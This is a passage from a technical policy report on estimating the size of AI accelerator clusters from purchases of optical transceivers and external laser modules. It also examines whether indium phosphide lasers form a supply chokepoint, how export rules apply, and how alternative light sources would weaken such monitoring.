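Knowing the speed of each module would resolve the ambiguity in this example. The servers use 800G modules and the switches use 1.6T modules, so the number of 800G modules equals the number of accelerators. A purchase of 18,432 800G modules and 27,648 1.6T modules points to a pluggable network with 18,432 accelerators, while a purchase of 46,080 800G modules and no 1.6T modules points to a co-packaged network with 46,080 accelerators.

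This method fails once servers and switches use the same module. In January, Dell'Oro Group (2026) expected most switch ports in AI back-end networks to run at 1.6T by 2027. If every link end had its own 1.6T module, a two-tier network would need 4 − 3*s* modules per accelerator, and 46,080 modules could serve anywhere from 11,520 to 46,080 accelerators.

A monitor also needs to know how many ports share a module, as with Huang's figure of six transceivers per GPU. Lambda counts 655,000 modules in the switching network of a 128,000-GPU data centre, or about five per GPU. A three-tier network has five switch ports per GPU, so Lambda apparently assumes one module for each port. The same switches would need half as many modules if each module served two ports.

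Counting ELS modules would help even if speeds are unknown. In Nvidia's switches each one serves eight ports, which would otherwise need four two-port modules. Adding four modules to the count for every ELS module therefore restores the old ratio, whatever the value of *s*:

accelerators = (transceivers + 4 × ELS modules) / 2.5

The formula gives 18,432 accelerators for 46,080 transceivers and no ELS modules, and 46,080 accelerators for the same number of transceivers plus 17,280 ELS modules. Cignal AI already uses a similar conversion for the whole market, basing its CPO forecast on shipments of laser modules and the equivalent number of pluggable ports. The formula assumes two tiers and Nvidia's ratio of lasers to ports, so it won't work for near-packaged engines with a different light source, for which a monitor would need the number of engines and the lanes in each.

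All these calculations require data on deliveries, and order data are a poor substitute in 2026. LightCounting reports that shortages have led the whole industry to place duplicate orders for nearly every component of fast modules. If a buyer ordered 46,080 modules from two suppliers but meant to accept only half of them, a monitor counting orders would overestimate the size of a pluggable cluster by a factor of two. LightCounting also warns that surplus stock piles up once demand falls. A state could equip a hidden cluster from that surplus without any unusual rise in production.

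### When scale-up networks become optical

Cignal AI expects co-packaged optics in scale-up networks in late 2028 or early 2029. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia will switch to them with its Feynman generation, because suppliers won't be able to deliver tens of millions of optical connections for Rubin Ultra in 2027. According to TrendForce, Broadcom expects copper to remain the main choice within racks until at least 2028. That forecast doesn't cover groups of GPUs that span several racks, such as 576 GPUs in eight of Nvidia's current racks.

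Switch sales are already becoming harder to interpret. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) links the sales growth to scale-up systems entering volume production. A monitor who treated all these switches as part of ordinary back-end networks would overestimate the number of accelerators.

Optical scale-up would cause a far larger error in the ELS formula's estimate. A monitor who mistook the example cluster's 41,472 scale-up ELS modules for back-end ones would calculate about 84,800 accelerators instead of 18,432. Nvidia's Rubin generation doubles scale-up bandwidth per GPU, which would make the error larger still.

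If the scale-up network uses pluggable modules instead, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix, the error appears in the transceiver count. CloudMatrix has 18 transceivers per accelerator, so 46,080 modules would serve only 2,560 accelerators. A monitor in China therefore needs to know whether a shipment is for Huawei's system before applying any formula for the back-end network.

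## Whether external lasers are a supply chokepoint

Counting laser modules helps a monitor only if someone can find out who buys them. That is easiest at a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few makers that someone can track or block access. External lasers look like a good candidate because two American companies hold most of the world's capacity in indium phosphide (InP), the semiconductor used in most data-centre lasers, and both have sold their output far in advance. But much of the raw material comes from China, and a Chinese company assembles Nvidia's laser modules, so no single government oversees the whole chain.

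### From indium to the finished switch

The laser supply chain begins with indium, which smelters recover as a by-product of zinc. Higher demand for lasers therefore does little to raise indium output, as 许 points out in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈*. China produced 70% of the world's indium in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures cited in Chen and Mo's Reuters report, *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*.

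Manufacturers combine purified indium with phosphorus to make indium phosphide (InP), grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into wafers called substrates. Chen and Mo report that Sumitomo Electric of Japan and the American company AXT together make almost 80% of the world's InP substrates. Japan's JX Advanced Metals makes about 10%. AXT is the smaller of the two leaders, so its share must be below 40%, but it makes most of its InP substrates in China and needs Chinese permits to export them.

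Coherent, one of the two large American laser makers, buys its substrates mainly from AXT. The other, Lumentum, relies mainly on Sumitomo and JX. Neither can change suppliers quickly, because a new supplier's wafers must first pass lengthy tests. In July 2026 Lumentum nevertheless reserved a minimum yearly quantity from AXT through 2031, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum*. Lumentum agreed to pay two deposits of $43.5 million each.

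Manufacturers then grow a stack of thin crystal layers on the substrate, and the laser will generate its light in these layers. Some laser makers grow these layers themselves, while others buy layered wafers from specialists such as VPEC and LandMark Optoelectronics in Taiwan. A laser factory then etches the wafer, cuts it into chips and tests them. Lumentum and Coherent together hold most of the world's InP capacity, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). Lumentum has five InP wafer factories.

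The laser chips then go into ELS modules, and the modules go into switches. Nvidia has named one company at each stage for its Spectrum-X Photonics switches. According to StorageReview, Lumentum supplies the laser chips, TFC Communication the laser module subassemblies and Foxconn the finished switch. An earlier list from Nvidia includes more companies and divides the work differently, with Lumentum, Coherent and Sumitomo as partners for ELS modules, TFC as one of several suppliers of fibres and connectors, and Fabrinet assembling switches alongside Foxconn.

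TFC may have taken on more of the work since then, or several companies may each build part of the module. TFC is unlikely to remain the only source of complete modules. In August 2026 Lumentum reported an initial order for ELS modules, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*.

| Stage | Main companies | Home country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
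| Indium metal | Zinc smelters | China, others | China 70% |
| InP substrates | Sumitomo Electric, AXT | Japan, US (AXT's plants are in China) | almost 80% together |
| InP substrates | JX Advanced Metals | Japan | about 10% |
| Layered wafers | VPEC, LandMark, some laser makers | Taiwan, others | – |
| Laser chips | Lumentum, Coherent | US | most InP capacity |
| ELS modules for Nvidia | TFC, Lumentum, Coherent, Sumitomo | China, US, Japan | – |
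| Switch assembly for Nvidia | Foxconn, Fabrinet | Taiwan, Thailand | – |

### Why high-power lasers are hard to make

Silicon can guide, split and modulate light, but it can't generate it efficiently. An electron that loses energy in silicon mostly produces heat. In indium phosphide (InP), which has a direct band gap of about 1.34 electronvolts, the electron can release that energy as a photon. A photon near 1310 nanometres carries about 0.95 electronvolts, so manufacturers grow layers of related compounds with a smaller band gap on the InP to get that wavelength. A switch with silicon optical engines therefore still needs lasers from an InP factory.

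The CW lasers in an ELS module are simpler than the EMLs in many pluggable transceivers in that they have no modulator. The difficulty is their high power, about 280 milliwatts per laser in Patel and colleagues' example. A laser inside a pluggable module can be weaker because it sits next to its modulators.

Designers usually get more light from one chip by making the laser longer and driving more current through it. Fewer of these longer chips fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a crystal defect. The extra current produces heat, which lowers the laser's efficiency and makes its wavelength harder to hold steady.

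Substrate quality matters too. AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, said in Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q2 revenue constrained by slower-than-expected China export permitting* (2025) that Chinese laser makers were learning to value substrates with few defects. AXT has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such substrates, but the claim is consistent with the physics.

InP factories also work on a small scale. According to 许, they still mostly use wafers 2 to 4 inches across, while advanced silicon factories use 12-inch wafers, which have nine times the area of a 4-inch wafer. Coherent has begun making lasers on 6-inch wafers, which have four times the area of its older 3-inch wafers, and says a larger share of the devices on them work. AXT's 6-inch substrates were only reaching pilot production in November 2026.

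### Evidence for a chokepoint

In July 2026, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told a conference in Paris that his company was shipping over 30% less than its customers wanted. A quarter earlier, Lumentum had put the gap at 25 to 30%. Hurlston thought even Lumentum and Coherent together couldn't satisfy Nvidia and the other customers, and he expected the indium phosphide (InP) shortage to become worse than the memory chip shortage. He said telecoms companies buy lasers by the hundred, while Nvidia and the large cloud companies want hundreds of millions.

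In March, Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion in each of the two companies to secure its share of supply. Its agreement with Coherent covers high-power CW lasers, ELS modules and the fibre arrays that connect to optical engines, so it applies directly to co-packaged switches.

The order books of all the main companies extend well into the future:

- **Lumentum** is sold out through 2028, according to Konrad Wang, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis whom Chen and Mo quote. In November the company announced a second large win in near-packaged or co-packaged optics, with purchase commitments of over $5 billion, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reports. That is about four times its total revenue in the latest quarter.
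- **Coherent** has orders that extend into 2028.
- **AXT** saw its order backlog grow from over $100 million to over $500 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. It has put every customer on allocation, so each gets only a share of what it wants. Most deliveries take more than nine months, 中财网's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026) adds.

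A new buyer who wanted many high-power lasers would have to join a long queue, and the makers would have good reason to ask who the buyer was. The makers would also have to explain to their existing customers why scarce parts were going to someone else.

On 2 November 2026 the chipmaker Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum in an all-stock deal that values Lumentum at $115 billion, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028 if shareholders and regulators approve.

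Marvell's purchase of Lumentum would combine Lumentum's lasers with Marvell's DSPs, drivers and amplifiers. One company would then have sales records for several parts of the same transceivers. Access to those records could help a monitor resolve the double counting that those parts cause. The merger wouldn't reduce the number of laser makers, because Marvell doesn't make lasers now.

### Why the case is weaker than it looks

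Pluggable transceivers also need InP lasers and account for most of today's shortage. According to Converge Digest's *Lumentum revenue soars 90% as AI data center optics drive record quarter*, Lumentum's managers had said the 30% gap was for EMLs, which go into pluggable modules. The 30% figure, the most widely quoted evidence for a shortage of external lasers, is therefore at least partly about a different product.

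The market for external lasers is still young. In August, Lumentum did not expect meaningful revenue from its most powerful lasers until late 2026. 鲍 reports in *Lumentum电话会* that the company expects volume shipments of those lasers to start in the second half of 2027, with large-scale deployment by its leading customer in 2028. Demand already exceeds what Lumentum can make, but the factories that will serve most of it are still expanding.

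Refusing to sell a buyer ELS modules wouldn't stop them from building a cluster, because they could use pluggable modules instead and pay a few percent more for the whole cluster. Both designs need InP lasers, so to deny the buyer optical links altogether, governments would also have to control the lasers for pluggable modules, and those lasers go to far more customers.

Buyers could also look to other suppliers. Sumitomo makes both substrates and lasers, and uses much of its substrate output itself, according to a source in China's photonics industry whom Chen and Mo interviewed. Han (2026) suggests in *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset* that Taiwanese companies may be able to enter the market for high-power CW lasers because the established makers can't meet demand. Liu (2026) reports in *GCS Holdings welcomes Marvell's Lumentum deal, locks in 2027 InP supply* that one candidate,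 the Taiwan-listed chip manufacturer GCS Holdings, has already secured its InP for 2027. Having substrates doesn't mean that GCS can make 280-milliwatt lasers.

China matters more to a monitor, because a Chinese laser industry could supply a hidden Chinese cluster without any foreign seller. In August 2025 Young estimated that China had about a third of the world's market for optical links in data centres but imported most of the devices in those links. He also saw China making a considerable effort to develop its own EMLs and lasers for silicon photonics.

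That effort has since grown fast. AXT's sales to Chinese laser makers more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*, and China now provides over half of AXT's revenue. The Nanjing company Casela has agreed to buy $25.4 million of InP wafers from AXT's Chinese subsidiary during 2027. China also has its own substrate makers, such as Yunnan Germanium, which is expanding its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year.

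More wafers don't necessarily mean more high-power lasers. Lumentum's managers said in August that Chinese InP factories had not yet had a material effect on its business, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. They credited Lumentum's better technology and yields in EMLs and in medium- and high-power lasers. They have an interest in saying so, but Lumentum's ability to charge high prices supports their claim. A Chinese maker might still be able to produce enough good lasers for a few clusters, at a cost that no commercial customer would accept.

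How long the shortage will last is also in dispute. New InP plants take two to three years to build, but Coherent has doubled its capacity a quarter earlier than planned, mainly by moving to larger wafers. It intends to more than double capacity again by the end of 2027. AXT plans to double its capacity in 2027. In April, LightCounting expected the transceiver shortage to fade by the end of 2026.

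That forecast now looks too optimistic for InP. Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still described InP as tightly constrained in late November, and AXT's managers say demand is growing faster than they can add capacity. Hurlston's warning also needs some caution because, as 许 points out, Lumentum's market value depends considerably on how long the shortage lasts.

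### Scarcity and control

Most of this evidence concerns scarcity, which means that customers want more lasers than the makers can supply. Control is different, because it requires someone who can see who is buying and refuse a sale. Lasers could be scarce but still easy to get for a buyer who pays enough. They could also be plentiful but come from only two companies, both of which need a government's permission to sell them.

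A hidden cluster would need very little of the market's supply. With co-packaged switches, the cluster of 18,432 accelerators needs 55,296 external lasers. If the largest customers really want hundreds of millions of lasers, that is well under 0.1% of their demand. A shortage might delay a state that needed so few, or make it pay several times the normal price, but would probably not stop it, because the state could buy from a broker or take lasers from another customer's spares.

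The same cluster needs even less as a share of the substrate market. Suppose, for illustration, that each laser chip takes up one square millimetre and only 30% of the chips work. A 6-inch wafer, with an area of about 17,700 square millimetres, would then yield about 5,300 good lasers, and eleven wafers would be enough for the cluster's switches. Chen and Mo report an average price of $5,000 per wafer, so the eleven would cost $55,000, or 0.1% of AXT's InP sales in a single quarter. Even if this estimate were too low by a factor of ten, a monitor would be looking for about a hundred wafers.

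At the same price, Casela's $25.4 million order would buy about 5,000 wafers of that size. Casela may well buy smaller ones, but diverting enough InP for a hidden cluster would hardly show in its accounts. Controls on substrates can pressure a whole industry, as China has demonstrated, but they are far too coarse to single out one cluster.

Controlling laser chips would be more useful, and the United States is best placed to do it because both leading makers are American. It could require them to report or refuse certain sales. It would need Japan's help to cover Sumitomo, and it would have no direct way to stop Chinese makers. China could also respond by withholding substrates.

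Suzhou TFC Optical Communication (TFC) is headquartered in Suzhou, near Shanghai, so Lumentum's American-owned laser technology passes through a Chinese company before it reaches Nvidia's switches. Chinese authorities could inspect TFC's records or stop its deliveries. An American agency could do neither, but it could ask Nvidia and Lumentum for their own records.

Those records would allow a rough check. Each of Nvidia's ELS modules contains eight lasers, so Lumentum should deliver about eight lasers to TFC for every module that TFC delivers. Suppose Lumentum sent 8 million laser chips, enough for a million modules, and Nvidia's suppliers received 950,000 modules. The other 400,000 chips might have failed during assembly, or they might have gone into 50,000 modules for another customer, enough for seven clusters like the example. An agency that couldn't inspect TFC's scrap would have trouble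 telling which.

This is most awkward if the suspected cluster is in China, because the government with the best view of module assembly would be the one under suspicion. For a cluster anywhere else, China's access to TFC could help if China were willing to share what it found. StorageReview names TFC but not the factory, and a plant outside China would also be subject to its host country's laws. Nvidia could also move the work to Lumentum, Coherent or Sumitomo, which it has listed as ELS partners, so China's hold over this stage may not last.

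### What the export rules cover

China's main rule is Notice No. 10 of 2025, which took effect on 4 February 2025. SMM's *Ministry of Commerce and General Administration of Customs* (2025) contains a translation. Exporters need a licence for indium phosphide and for trimethylindium and triethylindium, two compounds that laser makers use to grow crystal layers. They also need one for the technology and data used to produce any of the three.

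The notice lists metallic tellurium and bismuth, but not indium metal, finished lasers or laser modules. An InP substrate therefore needs a licence to leave China, while a laser made in China from the same substrate does not need one under this notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Chen and Mo quote, thinks this is deliberate, because controlling the materials lets Beijing slow foreign production of optical modules without blocking the finished products that Chinese companies sell.

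AXT immediately needed a permit for every customer order, and it received the first only in late June 2025, almost five months after the rule took effect. The table combines the quarterly figures Semiconductor Today reported for AXT, including those in *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026).

| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue | Export permits |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $9.1 million | Not yet required |
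| Q1 2025 | $3.8 million | Required from 4 February |
| Q2 2025 | $3.6 million | First permit in late June |
| Q3 2025 | $13.1 million | More permits in July and August |
| Q4 2025 | $8.0 million | Fewer than AXT expected |
| Q1 2026 | $13.6 million | More than AXT expected |
| Q2 2026 | $30.7 million | New approvals from late May |
| Q3 2026 | $54.3 million | – |

Until early 2026, AXT's InP revenue rose and fell with the permits. Its growth since then also has other causes, such as higher prices, larger wafers and sales inside China. The average price of a 6-inch InP wafer has risen 250% since the controls began.

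Delays continued into 2026. AXT said in May that permits were "the most significant challenge we currently face". American and Chinese negotiators discussed the problem before their presidents met that month, and Coherent's chief executive travelled to China with the US delegation partly to raise it. *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) reports that China began approving another batch of exports in late May, but that industry sources called the relief limited. By November, AXT had most of the permits it needed for the rest of the year.

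The Chinese government has control in the full sense because it can let one shipment go and hold up another. It has used that power on a material that American companies badly need. Japan's position limits the effect. Sumitomo told Reuters that the Chinese rules had not affected its production so far.

American rules seem to restrict lasers less. As of 2024, entry 6A005 of the US Commerce Control List covered individual single-mode semiconductor lasers at wavelengths up to 1510 nanometres only if they emitted more than 1.5 watts. An external laser of 280 milliwatts is far below that. ELS modules had no entry of their own. A seller could still need a licence if the customer was on the US Entity List, because the United States restricts exports of even ordinary goods to listed companies. But a shell company that isn't on the list could presumably buy such lasers without a licence, unless the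 seller knew they were meant for a forbidden use.

### Whether licence files hold the records a monitor wants

China's export permit system already produces some of the information that procurement monitoring needs. AXT must apply separately for each customer order, so the Ministry of Commerce should know who is buying InP substrates from its Chinese plants and when. AXT usually hears back on a first application within 45 business days, and often sooner on repeat applications. The ministry also distinguishes between customers. In August 2025 it allowed AXT to resume shipments to "certain additional customers", according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Tongmei receives China export permits to resume shipping InP substrates* (2025).

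But the files are poorly suited to finding clusters because they cover substrates. The customer on a substrate licence makes lasers or grows crystal layers, several stages before anyone builds a switch. It may use the same batch of wafers for home broadband equipment, sensors and data-centre lasers. AXT understands the rules to be aimed at military uses, so officials have little reason to ask how many lasers will end up in AI clusters.

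Access is another problem, because the files belong to one government, which may itself be under investigation. The United States also limits access. BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, requires companies to file licence applications electronically and has a special form for details of the end users, but it keeps the applications confidential unless the Secretary or Under Secretary agrees to release them. A treaty would have to give inspectors a right to see such records or at least to ask questions about them.

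A licence for each order of high-power laser chips or ELS modules would be much closer to what a monitor needs. The quantity would indicate how much switch bandwidth the lasers could serve, and the application could name the switch maker that would use them. Existing licensing systems show that governments can process applications for individual orders, although AXT's experience suggests that legitimate customers would face delays. A government could reduce those delays by requiring sellers to give notice of each sale instead of seeking permission, which would provide the same records but no power to block a sale.

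Export licensing does not cover domestic trade. AXT's managers see this as an advantage of the Chinese market, since they need no licence to sell substrates to laser makers there. China already has companies that refine indium, make InP substrates, produce lasers and assemble ELS modules. It still appears to depend most on foreign companies for high-power laser chips. If its laser makers can produce those chips, a Chinese switch maker could obtain all its external lasers without any cross-border sales.

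## Other light sources that could replace external lasers

The formulas for estimating a cluster's size from its ELS modules are based on Nvidia's current design, in which one module holds eight lasers and serves eight 800G ports. Several companies are developing light sources with a different ratio, and others are working on links that need no ELS module. Some of these alternatives would also avoid indium phosphide (InP), so a monitor watching the small group of InP laser makers would miss them.

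### More lasers in each module

Lightmatter's Guide puts many lasers on one chip. A single module can supply light for up to 51.2 terabits per second, eight times as much as one of Nvidia's ELS modules. Two Guide modules could therefore supply a switch with 100 terabits per second of bandwidth, which Lightmatter says would otherwise need about 18 conventional modules. At Nvidia's ratio, the switch would need 16 conventional modules, as in the SN6810.

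The company argues that conventional modules can't simply use stronger lasers, because dirt on a connector absorbs light and a few hundred milliwatts can be enough to damage the fibre. Manufacturers have therefore had to double the number of modules whenever they doubled a switch's bandwidth, and the modules compete with data cables for space on the front panel.

A second version, Guide DR, is easier to compare with Nvidia's modules because it supplies light for the same kind of link. It is liquid-cooled, the size of a standard server network card, and sits inside the machine. Lightmatter says it supports 256 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and its *Guide DR* product page lists 64 lasers. Each laser still serves four lanes, or one 800G port, but each module serves 64 ports.

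With Guide DR, the switches in the example cluster of 18,432 accelerators would need 864 laser modules instead of 6,912. A monitor who multiplied 864 by eight would infer 6,912 switch ports and, in a two-tier network, only 2,304 accelerators, but one who counted lasers instead of modules would still get the right answer.

Even the laser count could become less reliable in later designs. Lightmatter's *Guide* page describes a system that detects a failed laser and tunes a spare on the same chip to the same wavelength. Such a chip contains more lasers than its bandwidth requires. It would also need replacing less often, so owners would order fewer spare chips.

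Lightmatter doesn't name the material that generates the light in Guide. It is probably InP, because silicon can't generate light efficiently. If so, the modules would change the count but still depend on InP.

### Several wavelengths in one fibre

Nvidia's switches send one wavelength through each fibre. Dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM) sends several closely spaced wavelengths through the same fibre, each carrying its own data. Ring modulators suit DWDM well because each ring responds to only a narrow band of wavelengths. Each ring in a row along one light channel can therefore put data on a different wavelength, as long as the light source supplies them all.

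The French company Scintil makes such a source by bonding small pieces of InP to a finished silicon chip from Tower Semiconductor. It etches the lasers only after bonding, which aligns them precisely with the light channels below. Matt Crowley, Scintil's chief executive, says in Laser Focus World's *A solution to the laser source bottleneck for DWDM copackaged optics?* (2026) that the same process could use gallium arsenide. For now, the product still needs InP and is still an external source.

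The news aggregator daily.dev reports that Scintil's chip supplies 8 or 16 wavelengths per fibre, so each fibre can carry up to 1.6 terabits per second. That is eight times what a fibre carries in Nvidia's switches. Tower and Scintil plan to ship tens of thousands of units.

Xscape Photonics, an American company, uses a frequency comb, a device that produces many evenly spaced wavelengths at once. Its first commercial product, FalconX, is a pluggable module with eight wavelengths, according to Converge Digest. Because FalconX follows existing industry standards, it might look the same as an ordinary ELS module in shipping records. In a prototype that Xscape built with Tower, a single external CW laser powers a chip that generates all the wavelengths, Converge Digest reports.

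The number of lasers these designs need per port depends on how many modulators share each laser. AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI have founded a group, the OCI MSA, to standardise optical links for scale-up networks. Its first specification uses four wavelengths in each direction, each carrying about 50 gigabits per second, according to Converge Digest's *OCI MSA Defines Silicon-Centric Optical PHY for AI Scale-Up*. An 800G connection therefore needs 16 modulators in each direction instead of four. If one laser still fed four modulators, the connection would need four lasers, and a monitor who assumed one laser per connection would overestimate the bandwidth fourfold.

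The error could be smaller, because slower modulators need less light and more of them could share a laser. A comb could even reverse the error by producing eight wavelengths from one laser. Counting wavelengths doesn't fix this either, since the same wavelength can serve many fibres. A monitor would need to know the design of the optical engine as well as the number of laser modules.

### Lasers on silicon without indium phosphide

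To remove the separate laser module, a manufacturer has to put the laser on the same chip as the modulators. Bonding the laser to silicon isn't enough, as Scintil's product shows. *Experimental Design Space Exploration of Ultra-Low Threshold Hybrid III-V/Si Quantum Dot Microring*, a 2026 paper on very small lasers bonded to silicon, cites a 2023 example of a single-chip design, an 800G transmitter with built-in lasers. Making such lasers last beside a hot switch chip is harder than building them.

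Quantum-dot lasers might be able to replace external lasers. They produce light from tiny islands of indium arsenide inside gallium arsenide, at a wavelength near the 1310 nanometres that Nvidia's switches use. The islands confine electrons tightly, which makes the lasers less sensitive to heat and crystal defects than ordinary ones. Quantum-dot lasers still contain a little indium but don't need an InP wafer.

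The most advanced example is a comb laser from Quintessent, a California company that bonds quantum-dot material to silicon. The laser produces eight wavelengths with a single control current, according to Semiconductor Today's *Quintessent raises $40m in oversubscribed Series A funding round* (2026). Quintessent presents its independence from InP as a selling point during the shortage. In August 2026 customers could get the laser only as an evaluation kit, and the company still had to test the laser's reliability and expand production.

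Other researchers skip the bonding and grow the laser directly on silicon. This is difficult because the atoms in the two crystals are spaced differently, which creates defects. *Low-Defect Quantum Dot Lasers Directly Grown on Silicon Exhibiting Low Threshold Current* (2025) reports laboratory lasers that keep a high output at elevated temperatures. The IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Study Achieves Efficient Integration of Quantum Dot Lasers on Silicon Chiplets* (2025) describes heat-stable lasers grown directly on silicon photonic chips, also in a laboratory.

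If a manufacturer used such lasers in co-packaged switches, a monitor would have no ELS modules to count, either in new switches or as spares. The lasers would arrive inside the optical engines, where a technician couldn't easily replace them.

### Surface-emitting lasers and microLEDs

The simplest way to eliminate external lasers is to have the data signal switch the light source directly. VCSELs, lasers that shine straight up from the surface of a gallium arsenide chip, already work this way in many short-range transceivers. MicroLEDs, developed for displays and usually made of gallium nitride, can do the same at lower speeds. Neither needs a modulator, an ELS module or an InP light source.

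Kohli and Teissier (2026) compare these designs with silicon photonics in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, the source of most figures below. They favour VCSELs and use reliability data from Coherent, which sells VCSELs. The energy figures cover the optical engine but not the host chip's input and output circuits. At 800G, each picojoule per bit (pJ/bit) amounts to 0.8 watts.

| Light source | Speed per lane (gigabits per second) | Reach | Energy (pJ/bit) |
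|---|---|---|---|
| VCSEL, fast lanes | 108 | 100 m | 0.9 |
| VCSEL, slower lanes in an array | 32 | 100 m | under 0.5, expected |
| MicroLED, Microsoft's Mosaic | 1.3–2 | 20–50 m | 3.6 |
| MicroLED, Avicena | 3.3 | bench test without a fibre link | about 1 |
| Silicon photonics, external lasers | 200 | kilometres | 5.4–6.7 |

The VCSEL figures come from prototypes and projections, while co-packaged switches with external lasers are already on sale. Converge Digest reports a newer claim from Avicena of only 0.08 pJ/bit at 4 gigabits per second, or about a third of a milliwatt per lane. One LED would use roughly that much power at the stated current of 0.1 milliamps, so the figure probably excludes the receiver and other electronics.

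Kohli and Teissier focus mainly on scale-up networks, where links run from about 30 centimetres to 30 metres. The back-end network of a large data centre needs some links much longer than 100 metres, but a small hidden cluster might not. The 70 or so racks of a 5,000-accelerator cluster would fit into four rows, each about 11 metres long, so VCSELs could probably serve every link.

The owner of such a cluster wouldn't have to wait for co-packaged VCSELs, because manufacturers have used VCSELs in pluggable transceivers for 25 years and have shipped hundreds of millions of them. Adtran's 0.8-watt linear module is a recent 800G example. This seriously weakens any plan to deny a small cluster its optical links by controlling InP lasers, although the owner would still have to buy transceivers that a monitor could count.

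Gallium arsenide also has chokepoints. China introduced export licences for gallium compounds in 2023, and some of the same companies work with both gallium arsenide and indium phosphide (InP). Coherent, for example, sells InP lasers and VCSEL arrays for co-packaged and near-packaged optics, and it expected revenue from that product line to start growing in the last quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today.

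#### Microsoft's Mosaic

Mosaic replaces a few fast lanes with hundreds of slow ones. An 800G link would use a square array of 400 microLEDs at 2 gigabits per second each, on a chip less than a millimetre across. The light travels through an imaging fibre, a cable with thousands of cores, of the kind used in endoscopes. At the other end, a detector much like a phone's camera sensor reads all the lanes at once. The lanes are slow enough that the link needs no DSP.

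*Mosaic* (Benyahya, Gomez Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with 100 lanes that together carry 200 gigabits per second. Benyahya and colleagues calculate that the design can reach 800 gigabits per second and distances of up to 50 metres, using up to 68% less power than today's optical links. Microsoft later estimated the saving more cautiously, at about 50%. It has since worked with the chipmaker MediaTek and other suppliers to fit the parts into a transceiver the size of a large thumb, and it expects a commercial release in late 2027.

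According to Microsoft Research's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*, Mosaic modules fit the cages of existing switches and network cards. Monitors could therefore count them like ordinary transceivers, but counting lasers would miss them, because they use microLEDs. If Microsoft achieved its long-term aim of putting microLEDs directly on the GPU, the light source would ship with the accelerator and there would be no separate module to count.

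### Going back to pluggable modules

An owner can already avoid ELS modules by buying switches with ordinary pluggable optics. Doing so gives up little, since co-packaged optics save only a few percent of a cluster's power and price.

The next table shows how much more power the 55,296 switch ports of the 18,432-accelerator cluster would use with pluggable modules than with co-packaged optics. It assumes the whole cluster uses about 40 megawatts, scaled down from Patel and colleagues' estimate of 435 megawatts for 200,000 accelerators. The estimates from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* include the circuits in the host chip, unlike those from Patel and colleagues.

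| Pluggable design and source | Extra power per 800G port | Extra power for the cluster | Share of cluster power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retimed, Patel and colleagues | 12 W | 660 kW | 1.7% |
| Retimed, *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training* | 7.2 W | 400 kW | 1.0% |
| Linear, *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training* | 0.8 W | 44 kW | 0.1% |

The penalty almost disappears with linear modules, because neither design uses a DSP in the optics. The first estimate is probably too high for this cluster because it uses figures for 800G modules, and the 1.6T modules at the switches need less power per port.

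A state that knew inspectors were counting ELS modules would probably accept these drawbacks. But it would then have to buy 27,648 more transceivers for the switches, and a monitor who counted both ELS modules and transceivers could still detect that.

Replacing external lasers with pluggable modules in scale-up networks would take much more power. At 20 pJ/bit, the modules would use 288 watts per accelerator to carry the 14.4 terabits per second of Nvidia's Rubin generation, compared with 72 watts at the 5 pJ/bit typical of copper. Huawei accepted this kind of increase in power use in CloudMatrix. An owner could also keep the scale-up network small enough for copper, though this would slow training.

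### How long eight ports per module will hold

Most alternatives are still far from large-scale use. The next table separates products on the market from samples and laboratory work.

| Light source | Stage in late 2026 | 800G ports per laser module | Needs InP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's ELS module | In production | 8 | Yes |
| VCSEL transceivers | In production | No laser module | No |
| Xscape's FalconX | Launched as a product | Depends on the engine | Probably |
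| Lightmatter's Guide DR | Samples due by the end of 2026 | 64 | Probably |
| Scintil's multi-wavelength source | Evaluation kit | Depends on the engine | Yes |
| Quintessent's comb laser | Evaluation kit | Depends on the engine | No |
| Microsoft's Mosaic | Prototype, release expected in late 2027 | No laser module | No |
| Quantum-dot lasers grown on silicon | Laboratory | No laser module | No |

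Scintil released its evaluation kit in March, according to Semiconductor Today's *Scintil releases DWDM laser source evaluation kit for scale-up AI networks* (2026). Customers use such kits to test a laser before they design it into a machine, and they still have to qualify the finished product. Crowley expects co-packaged optics to reach scale-up networks in 2028. These networks would be the first large market for multi-wavelength sources.

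Nvidia's back-end switches will therefore probably keep the ratio of eight ports per laser module through 2027. The ratio should hold longer for switches already in use, since their owners will need matching spares. From 2028, a monitor who knew only the number of laser modules could be wrong by a factor of eight or more. The monitor would need at least the model of each module and of the switch or accelerator it feeds.

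Faster lanes could change the ratio of bandwidth to laser modules even if the module stayed the same. Kohli and Teissier cite academic work on increasing the speed of ring modulators towards 400 gigabits per second, twice today's speed. If each laser still fed four lanes, Nvidia's eight-laser module would then serve the equivalent of 16 ports at 800G, and a monitor using the old ratio would miss half the bandwidth.

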